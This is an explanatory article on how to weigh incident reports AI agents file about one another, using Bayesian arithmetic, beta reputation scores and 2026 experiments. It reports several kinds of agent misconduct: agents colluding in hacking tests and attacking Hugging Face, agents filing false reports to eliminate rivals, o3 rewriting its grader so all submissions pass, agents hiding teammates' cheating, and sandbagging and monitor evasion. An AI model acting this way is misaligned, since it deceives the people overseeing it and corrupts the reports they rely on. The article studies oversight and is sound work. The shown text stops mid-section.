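# Weighing the incident reports AI agents file about each other: lessons from online reputation systems

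## What a peer report is and what its receiver has to decide

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies often run many of them side by side, so one agent can see another break a rule, for example by opening files it had no permission to read or tampering with a test. An incident report is a claim by one AI agent that another broke a stated rule. Some of these reports are false, and the receiver can seldom tell which ones at a glance. People who run online markets and file-sharing networks have faced a similar problem since the early 2000s. They turned to reputation systems, which use records of past behaviour as a guide to whom to trust.

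In mid-September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on two new hotlines, the AI Contact Hotline and agenthotline.ai, through which AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, built the AI Contact Hotline. According to Multiplayer.it's Italian article *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* (2026), an agent reaches Greenblatt's hotline with an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to load a page. The agent can put its report in the body of the request (the POST method) or in the web address itself (the GET method). GET works even for an agent that can do little more than load pages, so the hotline can serve agents in isolated environments with very limited network access. Agenthotline.ai suits agents with freer access, which can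 send a POST request from the command line.

Greenblatt, who posts on the forum LessWrong as ryan_greenblatt, invites AIs to contact him through the hotline and asks anyone who is not an AI not to use it. He also posts his public encryption keys in several places and tells readers to distrust them if they do not match, so a sender can be fairly sure of reaching the right person. The request itself does not show Greenblatt who sent it, because it contains only a network address and whatever the sender chose to write. A person could pose as an agent, and one agent could pose as another.

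Email gives a receiver no better evidence of who sent a report. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published two messages from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents. Neither message accused another agent of anything, but both illustrate the problem. One sender described setting up an email identity with no domain name, bank card or phone number; other mail servers accepted six of its seven messages. The second sender gave a web address for verifying its identity, which proves at most that the sender controls a website. That sender had also surveyed the sign-up forms of several hundred online communities and published the tool, so a sceptical reader could rerun the survey regardless of who sent the email. Incident reports can rarely be checked this way, because they concern something that happened once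 and the evidence is often in logs that belong to somebody else.

Receivers have reason to tolerate such weak credentials, because another agent may be the only witness. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers gave a talk on their investigation of an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Since May, agents in separate hacking tests had been exchanging messages and helping each other finish the tests, and no human had noticed. This seems to have started when researchers failed to give one model a file it needed and the model went looking for help.

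### Ignore, check or act

The reporter is the agent that files a report, the subject is the agent accused, and the receiver is the person or system that must respond. A check is an examination of the evidence behind the report by a person or a model, such as reading the subject's logs, and it takes time or other resources. It ends in a verdict of confirmed or refuted, which may be wrong. A report is false if the subject did not break the rule, whatever the reporter's motive, so an honest misreading of a log and a deliberate smear both count.

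A receiver can ignore the report, check it, or act on it without checking. Ignoring it does no harm if the subject is innocent, but if the subject is guilty, it can allow serious harm to continue. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists recent cases in which agents broke out of testing environments to infiltrate outside companies and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Official reporting rules do not reliably bring such incidents to light, so if a receiver discards a report, the incident may not be discovered any other way.

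A receiver that acts without checking suspends the reported agent, cuts off its access or undoes its work on the reporter's word alone. This is the fastest way to stop a guilty agent, but if the agent is innocent, it destroys useful work and lets down the people who were relying on it. It also lets anyone stop a rival's agent by filing a false report. Checking first avoids most cases of punishing an innocent agent or leaving a guilty one alone, but it takes the examiner's time or computing power, and a guilty agent may carry on in the meantime. Multiplayer.it advised verifying every report before believing it, since the reporting agent may be mistaken or someone may have manipulated the report. This is sound advice as long as the receiver has the resources to check and can tolerate the delay.

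Arithmetic shows why a receiver cannot take a report at face value. Suppose that 2% of the agents on a platform have broken a particular rule (the base rate), and that a guilty agent draws a report 60% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time. A report is then 20 times as probable if the subject is guilty as if it is innocent. This ratio, 60 divided by 3, is called the likelihood ratio. But because so few agents are guilty to begin with, an agent that draws a report has only about a 29% chance of being guilty.

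Now take 1,000 agents. Twenty are guilty, and 12 of those draw a report. The other 980 are innocent, but 3% of 980 is about 29, so there are some 41 reports and only 12 of them are true. In symbols:

P(guilty | report) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.012 / 0.0414 ≈ 0.29

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the report, the odds of guilt are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 20 makes them 20 to 49, which is again 29%. The subject is probably innocent, even though 97% of innocent agents draw no report, because there are so many more innocent agents than guilty ones that false reports outnumber true ones even at a small error rate.

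A report's reliability depends more on how rarely reporters accuse innocent agents than on how many guilty ones they catch. If reporters caught every guilty agent instead of 60% of them, the probability that a reported agent is guilty would rise only to 40%. Cutting false reports from 3% to 1% of innocent agents would raise it to 55%. For a single report to be 90% reliable at this base rate, reporters could accuse no more than about one innocent agent in 700. The base rate matters just as much. If 10% of agents had broken the rule, the original reporters would be right 69% of the time. These figures are invented, and the real rates of true and false reporting have to come from experiments with actual models.

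The right decision depends on the loss from each mistake as well as on the 29% probability. Suppose the loss is 100 units for leaving a guilty subject alone, 40 for punishing an innocent one, and 5 for running a check, which always gives the right verdict.

| Choice | Cost if the subject is guilty | Cost if the subject is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 100 | 0 |
| Act without checking | 0 | 40 |
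| Check, then follow the verdict | 5 | 5 |

At a 29% probability of guilt, the expected loss is 29 units from ignoring the report (0.29 × 100), 28.4 from acting on it (0.71 × 40) and 5 from checking it. Checking has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of guilt is between 5% and 87.5%. Only 8 of the roughly 959 unreported agents are guilty, less than 1%, so an unreported agent falls well below that range. A report that is probably false can therefore still be worth having, because it helps the receiver choose which agents to check.

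All of this depends on a check using few resources. If a check used more than about 28.6 units, it would never be the best choice at any probability, and the receiver would have to risk one of two errors with nearly equal expected losses. Wrong verdicts make checks less useful, because the receiver can still make either error after checking. A receiver with more reports than it can check therefore needs some way to tell a report that is 29% likely to be true from one that is 5% or 90% likely, and the obvious thing to look at is who sent it.

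### Conduct and reliability as a witness

A reputation system gathers information about how participants have behaved, summarizes it as ratings, and uses the ratings to decide how to treat those participants next. *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) describes several early settings. Buyers and sellers in online auctions such as eBay used ratings to choose whom to deal with. In file-sharing networks, where users download from one another's computers, reputation systems were meant to find peers that supply the file they promise. EigenTrust, for example, does this by spreading trust outward from a few participants trusted from the start. The paper focuses mainly on networks of mobile devices that pass along each other's data, in which some devices fail to do their share.

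One of the systems they review is especially similar to an incident hotline. Karl Aberer and Zoran Despotovic designed it for peer-to-peer networks, and it stored only complaints. A participant who wanted to know about a stranger asked several others for the complaints on file about that stranger, and could then look up complaints about whoever had filed them.

Buchegger and Le Boudec begin their paper with a trade-off that any such system faces. A participant who relies only on first-hand experience is safe from liars but learns slowly and makes no use of what others have found out. Listening to others speeds up learning but exposes the participant to false accusations and false praise. Participants who compete also have a motive to accuse each other falsely, since discrediting a rival improves their own relative standing. The receiver of an incident report is usually worse off than a participant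 in one of these networks, because it has no first-hand experience of the agent being reported.

Buchegger and Le Boudec's most useful point for incident reports is that how well an agent behaves is separate from how reliably it reports on the behaviour of others. They call the first "reputation" and the second "trust", and each participant in their system keeps both ratings for every other participant it cares about. They criticised Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail, whose beta reputation system computes ratings from counts of good and bad outcomes, for combining the two. In that system, a participant with good ratings for its own behaviour also carried more weight when it rated others. Buchegger and Le Boudec objected that a liar out to damage someone's reputation can behave normally in everything else.

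Judging an AI agent's reports by its conduct can lead a receiver to believe false reports or dismiss true ones. A coding agent might never break a rule itself but misread unfamiliar commands as sabotage, so that most of its accusations are false. A receiver who weighted reports by conduct would keep believing it, and would also believe an agent that kept its record clean on purpose so that one damaging lie would get through. The same receiver would discount reports from accomplices. The OpenAI agents that helped each other through their hacking tests had behaved badly, but they were better placed than anyone to describe what had happened. Marking down their testimony because of their conduct would have meant discounting the best evidence available.

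The two quantities may still be related. An agent willing to cheat on its task may well be more willing than most to lie about its neighbours, and a receiver who knows nothing else about a reporter could reasonably give its conduct some weight. But verdicts from checks on the reporter's earlier reports are direct evidence, while its conduct is only indirect. The reporter score is an estimate built from those verdicts. Buchegger and Le Boudec had no verdicts. They held that a participant's true behaviour could not be proved beyond doubt, so they rated a witness by how closely its reports agreed with what the listener already believed. A receiver who can check even a fraction of the reports it receives has better evidence than that agreement.

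### The case for verification

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that the digital environments they share with people should allow it. Whistleblowing in this sense is narrower than incident reporting because it always breaks a duty of secrecy, though it may also serve the public. An agent free to disclose whatever it likes could leak confidential material while claiming to do good, and attackers may exploit a reporting channel to get at privileged information. The paper therefore concludes that any such scheme needs monitoring, authorised channels, verification, and protection against false reports and deliberate gaming.

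Under one proposal, an agent's disclosure would count as protected whistleblowing only if it passed several tests. The agent must have had privileged access to the information and must allege real wrongdoing. The claim must be internally consistent and must not contradict highly reliable evidence such as logs. The agent must also report first to the organisation's internal compliance office, except in urgent cases, when it may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. If the disclosure passes, the institution replaces the agent's name with a pseudonym, stores the real identity in a vault that only designated investigators can open, and begins an investigation.

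This is an argument and an untested design. The consistency test would stop only careless liars, because a coherent accusation about something the logs never recorded would pass. The test is best understood as a quick filter before the real check, and it doesn't help the receiver choose between two reports that both pass.

The formal scheme also covers only disclosures about an agent's producer, the organisation that built or deployed it. Slavkovik and colleagues limited it this way partly to avoid what they call "random snitching". They consider reports about other agents perhaps the hardest case to argue for, since it is unclear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour. Their account of what agents can observe suggests how honest mistakes would arise. An agent may watch another agent act and follow its tasks to some extent, but it has no access to that agent's specification.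 For example, it can see a file disappear without knowing that the other agent had orders to delete it.

The reporters' pseudonyms protect them from retaliation but can make them hard to score. A receiver can build up a record of an agent's reports as long as the agent keeps the same pseudonym. If every report came under a new one, each reporter would look like a newcomer, and only the investigators with access to the vault could connect a new accusation to the same agent's earlier false ones.

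## How often AI agents report truly, falsely or not at all

A receiver that knows nothing about a particular reporter has to start with what experiments have found about agents in general. An agent can accuse an innocent subject, deliberately or by mistake, or stay silent about a guilty one. An agent prone to one of these failures may not be prone to the others, so the receiver needs at least two figures: the share of guilty subjects that an agent reports and the share of innocent subjects that it reports. Several experiments from 2026 give a rough idea of both.

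### False reports that remove a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three settings in which agents compete and can report each other. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social media platform. Each round, a language model plays 64 users who vote for the post they like best, and an agent earns one point per vote. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and five simulated users pick the winner. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a shared lake that starts with 3,000 fish. The fish breed, but if the agents catch too many, the stock collapses and nobody earns anything more. Each setting has rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct for fisheries.

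A run lasted up to 15 rounds. Besides making its ordinary move, an agent could report any other agent and give a reason. The instructions told agents that reporting violations was everyone's responsibility and that a report might get the reported agent banned. In the basic version of the scheme, the receiver removed any reported agent at once, without checking the report, and the removed agent earned nothing after that.

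Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the bad ones by giving a Qwen3-Next model extra training (finetuning) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples were unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fish, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents got an aggressive prompt instead of extra training. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs, and the most explicit one told them to use the report tool to get rid of competitors.

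The finetuned bad agents filed mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the agents stood to gain. A marketing agent benefits when any rival disappears, whether or not that rival broke a rule. In the fishery, overfishing threatens everybody's income, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the real offenders. Some marketing agents stated the motive of removing rivals in their reasoning. One reported a competitor because the competitor's post about a speaker might be taking away customers.

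Access to evidence may matter as well as strategy. Fishery agents could see what every other agent had caught in the previous round, while marketing agents saw only a handful of top posts and chatbots saw only their last opponent's answer. The fishery agents therefore had better evidence as well as a better motive. But good evidence was evidently not enough to keep the agents with aggressive prompts honest. They saw the same catches, and even those told only to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the finetuned agents did.

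With finetuned bad agents, the basic scheme removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings. Ye and Steinhardt scored the scheme on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents, with 1 meaning no better than removing agents at random. It scored 1.33 in marketing, 1.10 in the chatbot competition and 3.14 in the fishery. When the prompt explicitly told bad agents to abuse the report tool, the scheme did worse than random removal, scoring below 1 in all three settings.

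The pattern held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the finetuning experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Bad agents filed false reports at about the same rate among 16 agents as among 64. Perhaps a false report is worth filing whenever the scheme allows it, or these models were not sophisticated enough to adjust to stiffer competition. Either way, a receiver should not assume that a small group of rivals is safe. Agents trained on 20,000 harmful examples filed more false reports than agents trained on 10,000.

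The exact rates of false reporting are less certain than the pattern. Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if a language model judge had found no violation by the subject, and this judge was lenient. When they had a stronger model review a sample of transcripts, it found violations by 110 of the 389 chatbot agents that the first judge had cleared, so some of the reports counted as false were probably true.

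The bigger difficulty is that half of the agents were bad by design, and a real platform might have far fewer. In the earlier invented example, 2% of agents are guilty, and honest reporters accuse 60% of guilty subjects and 3% of innocent ones. If each agent has one possible reporter, drawn at random, and abusive reporters accuse 30% of subjects regardless of guilt (also an invented figure), a minority of abusive reporters can quickly make the evidence unreliable.

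| Abusive reporters | Guilty subjects reported | Innocent subjects reported | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a reported agent is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3% | 20 | 29% |
| 10% | 57% | 5.7% | 10 | 17% |
| 50% | 45% | 16.5% | 2.7 | 5% |

If one reporter in ten is abusive, the likelihood ratio halves, because those reporters file more than half of all false reports. The share of guilty agents that get reported hardly changes, so a receiver that tracked only how many offenders it caught would not notice the problem.

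### Honest mistakes

An honest agent can still misread what it sees. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments in which AI models audit other agents' logs. The evaluation group METR (2025) published a collection of 10,919 such logs, called MALT. People reviewed about a quarter of them and labelled any misconduct they found, so researchers can compare an AI auditor's answers with these labels.

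Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The auditors looked for reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, which is doing badly on purpose. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program but instead rewrote the function that graded it so that every submission would pass, and all the auditors caught this. With false alarms on 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR's best auditors had caught 80% to 90% of misconduct at the same false alarm rate.

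The researchers chose the 5% setting. Auditors can be more or less quick to suspect misconduct, and Hall and Thompson found that trying harder to catch every case produced more false alarms to sift through. At 5%, the likelihood ratio is about 16 for sandbagging (80 divided by 5) and close to 20 for reward hacking.

Even an auditor this good, with no reason to lie, would be wrong about most of the agents it flagged if misconduct were rare. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. These offences differ from those in MALT, but they give an idea of the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, only 25% to 29% of the auditor's accusations would be correct.

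MALT may also make auditors look better than they are. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, so its researchers told a model to sabotage its tasks and then edited mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. METR warns that these staged cases are often obvious and that real ones could be subtler.

An assigned auditor also differs from an agent that volunteers a report, because the auditor has a definition of the offence and a complete log, and must give an answer on every case. A volunteer sees only what it happens to encounter and chooses whether to report it. It also usually cannot read the other agent's private reasoning. METR found that access to reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, so a volunteer may notice a rigged test but miss deliberate underperformance.

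It is harder to say whether volunteers would raise more or fewer false alarms than auditors. They might report only the most glaring cases, which would make their accusations more reliable, or they might jump to conclusions from partial evidence. The audit results are best taken as a guide to what a model can work out from good evidence when it has nothing to gain.

Auditors can also err by being too trusting. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it relied on AI models to read about 1,300 transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A reporter with this habit would clear a guilty agent whenever it had a plausible explanation. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs when Hall and Thompson used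 METR's original prompt.

### Silence

An agent that has not been asked to report misconduct can know about it and not mention it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested this with 420 teams, each made up of three agents running the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers had scripted. Each of the three agents had a coding task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. For example, a test might require 1900 to count as a leap year, which it was not. In 140 of the teams, the scripted agent said in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer straight into its code, and that everyone did this. The researchers then checked whether the other agents, which had not been asked to report on each other, mentioned it in their final reports to the user.

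The researchers also told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. In those teams, 31.0% of agents mentioned the cheating, compared with 29.0% in the other teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that auditors make no difference to reporting in general, because the confession was in the chat and an agent might reasonably have assumed that the auditor would find it there.

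Reporting depended far more on which model an agent ran than on whether there was an auditor. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the cheating in 90% of cases without an auditor and 97% with one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87% of cases either way. The other five models reported it in 0% to 20% of cases. The 120 Claude agents produced 108 of the 126 reports, and the other 300 agents produced 18. None of the seven models had a rate close to the overall average of 30%.

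One of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed silent because it didn't know about the cheating. It submitted its work as soon as the tests passed and never opened the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have reported cheating it knew about. The other four were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus. When the scripted agent posted a message, 85% to 98% of the agents running these models read it, so most of them knew about the cheating and didn't report it.

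Most of them had also cheated. In the teams where the scripted agent confessed, between 77% and 98% of the agents running these four models cheated, some before the confession appeared. An agent that had cheated and then reported its teammate would have drawn attention to its own shortcut. No Claude agent cheated in any team. The Claude agents may have reported the cheating because their training had made them more forthcoming, or because they had nothing to hide, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Across these models, good conduct and willingness to report went together, which is some support for giving conduct a little weight when the receiver has no better evidence.

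Ozer and colleagues measured reporting only in teams where the scripted agent had admitted to cheating. They therefore know how often each model reported a guilty teammate, but not how often it would have accused an innocent one. A model that mentions 90% of real offences is still a poor reporter if it accuses innocent teammates just as often.

An agent that stays silent unprompted may report readily when asked. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, gave four models simulated tasks such as checking the status of a reservation. The page the assistant had to read contained a message from one AI to another. In the harmful versions, the message requested an action such as cancelling the booking without permission and concealing the change. When the message was in plain text and the user had given no instructions about such messages, the assistant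 told the user about a message meant for another AI in only 16 of 128 sessions, all involving Claude Sonnet 4.6. A looser count that includes any mention of an incoming message gives 36.

The researchers then added one sentence asking the assistant to tell the user if it came across messages addressed to other AI agents, and it did so in 127 of 128 sessions. The instruction helped less when the message was in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Reports of harmful messages in the cipher rose from none to 70 of 128, with large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0 of 32 to 32 of 32, while a Qwen model reported 8 of 32. Claude reported 4, mainly because its provider's filter blocked most of those sessions.

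Passing on a message is easier than accusing another agent of breaking a rule, since the message itself is the evidence and the user had described exactly what to look for. But a change from 16 to 127 is large enough that a receiver should not take an agent's silence as unwillingness if nobody has asked it to report. Ye and Steinhardt ran into the same problem in early trials, where their chatbots rarely considered reporting even when an opponent's answer was plainly harmful. They added a reminder to every agent's instructions, so the reports they counted in the chatbot setting came from agents that had just been reminded.

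### Starting assumptions for an unknown reporter

When an unknown agent files a report, the receiver should first consider whether a false report would benefit that agent as much as a true one. It would if the reporter and the subject compete for the same customers or the same place on a leaderboard. In that case, the receiver should treat the report mainly as a reason to check, and allow for the possibility that a substantial share of such reporters are abusive. An interest in the outcome doesn't by itself disqualify a reporter. For example, a fishery agent that reports an overfisher is protecting its own income, but it gains most by naming the right culprit.

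If the reporter has nothing to gain and has seen good evidence, a reasonable optimistic assumption is a likelihood ratio of 16 to 20, roughly what the best auditors achieved. The ratio should be lower for a reporter that has seen only fragments of the evidence. Where the base rate is around 2%, none of these assumptions would justify punishing an agent based on one unchecked report.

An agent's silence should count as much stronger evidence of innocence for some models than for others. Suppose a subject has a 2% chance of being guilty and another agent was in a position to know. If that agent reports 90% of guilty subjects and 3% of innocent ones, its silence cuts the chance of guilt to about 0.2%. If it reports only 6% of guilty subjects, as the five models other than Claude did on average, its silence leaves the chance at about 1.9%. The operators of a platform full of such agents could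 go months without receiving an incident report and learn almost nothing about whether the agents were behaving. Explicitly asking agents to report is an easy first step, though it may bring in more false reports as well as more true ones.

These rates come from particular models in particular tests, and a new version of a model may behave differently. An organisation that runs its own agents can measure their rates by staging incidents, as Ozer and colleagues did. The trials should include innocent subjects whose behaviour looks suspicious, such as an agent that deletes a file because it was told to, and some should use reporters that would benefit from the subject's removal. Sixty trials per model are plenty to distinguish a 90% reporting rate from a 20% one. Measuring the rate of false reports takes more trials because they are rarer. If a model makes no false accusations in 300 trials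 with innocent subjects, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but 60 such trials would rule out only rates above about 5%.

Staged trials can still mislead, because an agent may recognise the test or face stronger temptations in real work. The first checks of real reports should reveal this. If the organisation expected 29% of reports to be true and its checks confirm only 10 of the first 100, either its agents are accusing more innocent subjects than they did in the trials or misconduct is rarer than it thought.

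## Scoring a reporter from the reports that were checked

Once a receiver has checked some of an agent's reports, it can start to judge the agent by its own record instead of by general assumptions about AI agents. Scoring the agent by the share of its checked reports that were confirmed would give 100% to an agent with one confirmed report and no others. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes a formula that avoids this problem and needs only two counts per agent.

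Let r be the number of an agent's reports that checks have confirmed and s the number they have refuted. Suppose the agent has some fixed reliability p, the probability that a report it files is true. The receiver does not know p and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Each confirmed report multiplies the plausibility of each value by p, which favours high values, and each refuted report multiplies it by 1 − p, which favours low ones. The result is a curve proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s, which statisticians call the Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution. The reporter score is the mean of this curve:

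score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no record scores 0.5, an agent with one confirmed report scores 0.67, and an agent with eight confirmed reports and two refuted ones scores 0.75. If the verdicts are right and the receiver picks reports to check at random, the score is the probability that the agent's next report is true.

Jøsang and Ismail designed the formula to score trading partners in online markets, where r and s stood for a customer's satisfaction and dissatisfaction. A customer with mixed feelings could add half a point to each. Scoring reporters adapts the formula by replacing a customer's opinion of a sale with a verdict on a report. Verdicts are better evidence than opinions but scarcer, because a customer can rate every purchase while a receiver can check only some reports.

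### Two reporters with the same score

A reporter with two of two reports confirmed and a reporter with eight of ten confirmed both score 0.75, but the receiver knows much more about the second.

| | Two of two confirmed | Eight of ten confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Chance that reliability is below 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Chance that reliability is above 0.9 | 27% | 9% |
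| Score if a check refutes the next report | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The difference between the two records doesn't matter for a decision about a single report, because either reporter's next report has a 75% chance of being true. The mean alone is not enough when the receiver has several reports from the same agent, because those reports will tend to be right or wrong together. If each reporter files five reports and the receiver acts on all of them, the chance that all five are false is 1.8% for the reporter with two verdicts and 0.5% for the one with ten. The mean also doesn't show which reporter the receiver would learn more about from another check. One more verdict moves the short record's score 2.6 times as far as the long one's.

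*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) makes the same point by comparing one good outcome out of two with 100 out of 200. It adds a second number, certainty, to each score. Certainty measures how far the curve has moved from the flat line that represents complete ignorance, and equals the area between the curve and that line where the curve is higher. It is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. It is 0.38 for two confirmed reports out of two and 0.52 for eight out of ten. For a given number of verdicts, certainty is lower when they conflict.

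Wang and colleagues also use certainty to score agents that pass on information about others. An agent that wrongly condemns a service provider after a single bad experience loses much less credit than one that does so after 100. A receiver could similarly ask reporters how sure they are and count a refuted report made with 30% confidence as 0.3 of a refuted report. But an agent could then smear a rival with little damage to its own score by calling every accusation tentative, so the receiver would also have to give tentative reports less weight.

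### Where the score starts

The added 1 and 2 in the formula have the same effect as one imaginary confirmed report and one imaginary refuted report. They represent the prior, which is what the receiver assumes before it has any verdicts. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, gives a more general version:

score = (r + C × a) / (r + s + C)

Here a is the starting score and C is the number of verdicts the starting score counts as. The original formula uses a = 0.5 and C = 2.

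A starting score of 0.5 would be too generous on the invented platform where 2% of agents are guilty and only 12 of 41 reports are true. Jøsang suggests using the average of the whole community and updating it over time, which here means a = 0.29. With C still at 2, a reporter with two confirmed reports out of two now scores 0.65, while one with eight out of ten scores 0.72. They tied before only because both started at 0.5, and the lower starting score reduces the shorter record's score more.

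The right value of C depends on how much reporters differ. If they are all about equally reliable, two verdicts on one of them should hardly change the receiver's estimate, so C should be large. With C = 10, the two reporters would score 0.41 and 0.55. If the platform has both careful reporters and habitual liars, a couple of verdicts are strong evidence of which kind a reporter is, so C should be small.

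Ye and Steinhardt used a beta score for reporters in their simulations of competing agents. They started each agent at 2/3 with a prior worth three verdicts, so one refuted report cut a new agent's score to 1/2, but the score could recover. The generous starting score did little harm in their scheme because an unknown agent's report led only to a check. Agents with lower scores could no longer trigger a check alone, though their reports still counted if others accused the same agent.

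Reporter scores improved the result in nine of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, compared with having a small language model check every report. On Ye and Steinhardt's measure, 1 is no better than removing agents at random. When the bad agents were finetuned, adding reporter scores raised the result from 1.89 to 2.30 in marketing and from 3.76 to 7.65 in the fishery, but lowered it from 1.89 to 1.41 in the chatbot competition. It is unclear why the chatbot result got worse. The scheme did about a third less checking there, and the small model's errors may have lowered honest reporters' scores. Ye and Steinhardt also tested scores that count false reports more heavily, which are meant to deter abuse rather than estimate reliability.

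### Forgetting old verdicts

The basic formula weights old and new verdicts equally. That works for a reporter that never changes, but a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an attacker can take over an agent with an excellent record. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. When a new verdict arrives, the receiver multiplies both r and s by this factor, then adds 1 to the count the verdict belongs to.

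With a factor of 0.9, the latest verdict counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so even a very long record counts as at most ten reports. With the original prior, even a reporter that has been right 5,000 times in a row cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92. With a factor of 0.5, the record counts as at most two reports, and the highest possible score is 0.75.

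In return, the score responds faster. Suppose a reporter has 25 confirmed reports and then files only false ones. Without forgetting, checks would have to refute 26 reports to bring its score below 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, seven are enough. But the score also overreacts to ordinary mistakes. With the same factor, one refuted report takes a reporter with a long perfect record from 0.92 to 0.83. Without forgetting, a reporter with 100 confirmed reports would drop only from 0.99 to 0.98.

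ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, calculated when forgetting is worthwhile. They modelled an agent that switches at random between four hidden states, in which it behaves well 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. They worked out the average squared difference between the beta score and the true probability that the agent would behave well at the next step.

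If the agent was more likely to switch states than to stay in one, forgetting only made the estimate worse. Its recent behaviour predicted its next action poorly, so the best forecast was its long-run average. Forgetting helped when the agent usually stayed in the same state for a while, because recent verdicts then came mostly from its current state. If the agent never changed, it was also best to forget nothing. ElSalamouny and colleagues concluded that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly rare, and that the results depend heavily on the choice of factor.

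Buchegger and Le Boudec's rule of thumb is to use a factor of 1 − 1/m if behaviour stays roughly constant over m observations. That gives 0.9 for ten observations and 0.99 for a hundred. ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that the rule includes no method for finding m. Wang and colleagues' method adjusts the factor automatically, according to how well an agent's past behaviour has predicted its present behaviour.

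AI agents may allow a simpler solution, because many of their changes happen at known times. If an operator announces that it has replaced an agent's model, the receiver can restart the counts on that date and use the old score as a prior with the weight of a few verdicts. Between updates, the receiver could gradually give older verdicts less weight, in case the agent changes without an announcement.

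### The effect of the reporter's surroundings

The beta score has a more serious weakness, which no choice of prior or forgetting factor removes. How often checks confirm an agent's reports depends on both the agent's judgement and how many guilty agents it comes across.

In this hypothetical example, three reporters each observe 1,000 peers. Ann and Ben are equally careful, and each reports 60% of the guilty peers and 3% of the innocent ones. Cal also reports 60% of the guilty peers, but he reports 12% of the innocent ones. Ann and Cal work where 20% of agents break the rule, and Ben works where only 2% do.

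| Reporter | Guilty peers | True reports | False reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (careful) | 200 | 120 | 24 | 83% |
| Ben (careful) | 20 | 12 | 29 | 29% |
| Cal (careless) | 200 | 120 | 96 | 56% |

Ben scores far below Ann, although his judgement is just as good. He also scores well below Cal, who is four times as likely to accuse an innocent peer. A receiver that ignored every reporter scoring under 0.5 would listen to Cal but not to Ben, whose reports may be the only warning of misconduct among his peers.

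Ben's 29% is still a correct forecast for his next report, as long as he stays in his group. It misleads when the receiver compares him with reporters in other groups or when he moves. If Ben joined Ann's group, 83% of his new reports would be true, but his score would take a long time to rise to that level. A receiver can also make the opposite mistake and adjust a score for a base rate it already reflects.

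Researchers who study discrimination have run into the same problem. One common test for bias in lending compares how often borrowers from different groups repay their loans. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. But as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* explains, repayment rates can differ even when the lender holds everyone to the same standard, because the groups may have different distributions of risk.

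### Measuring the two rates separately

The remedy is to replace the single score with two separate rates:

catch rate = guilty peers reported / guilty peers observed

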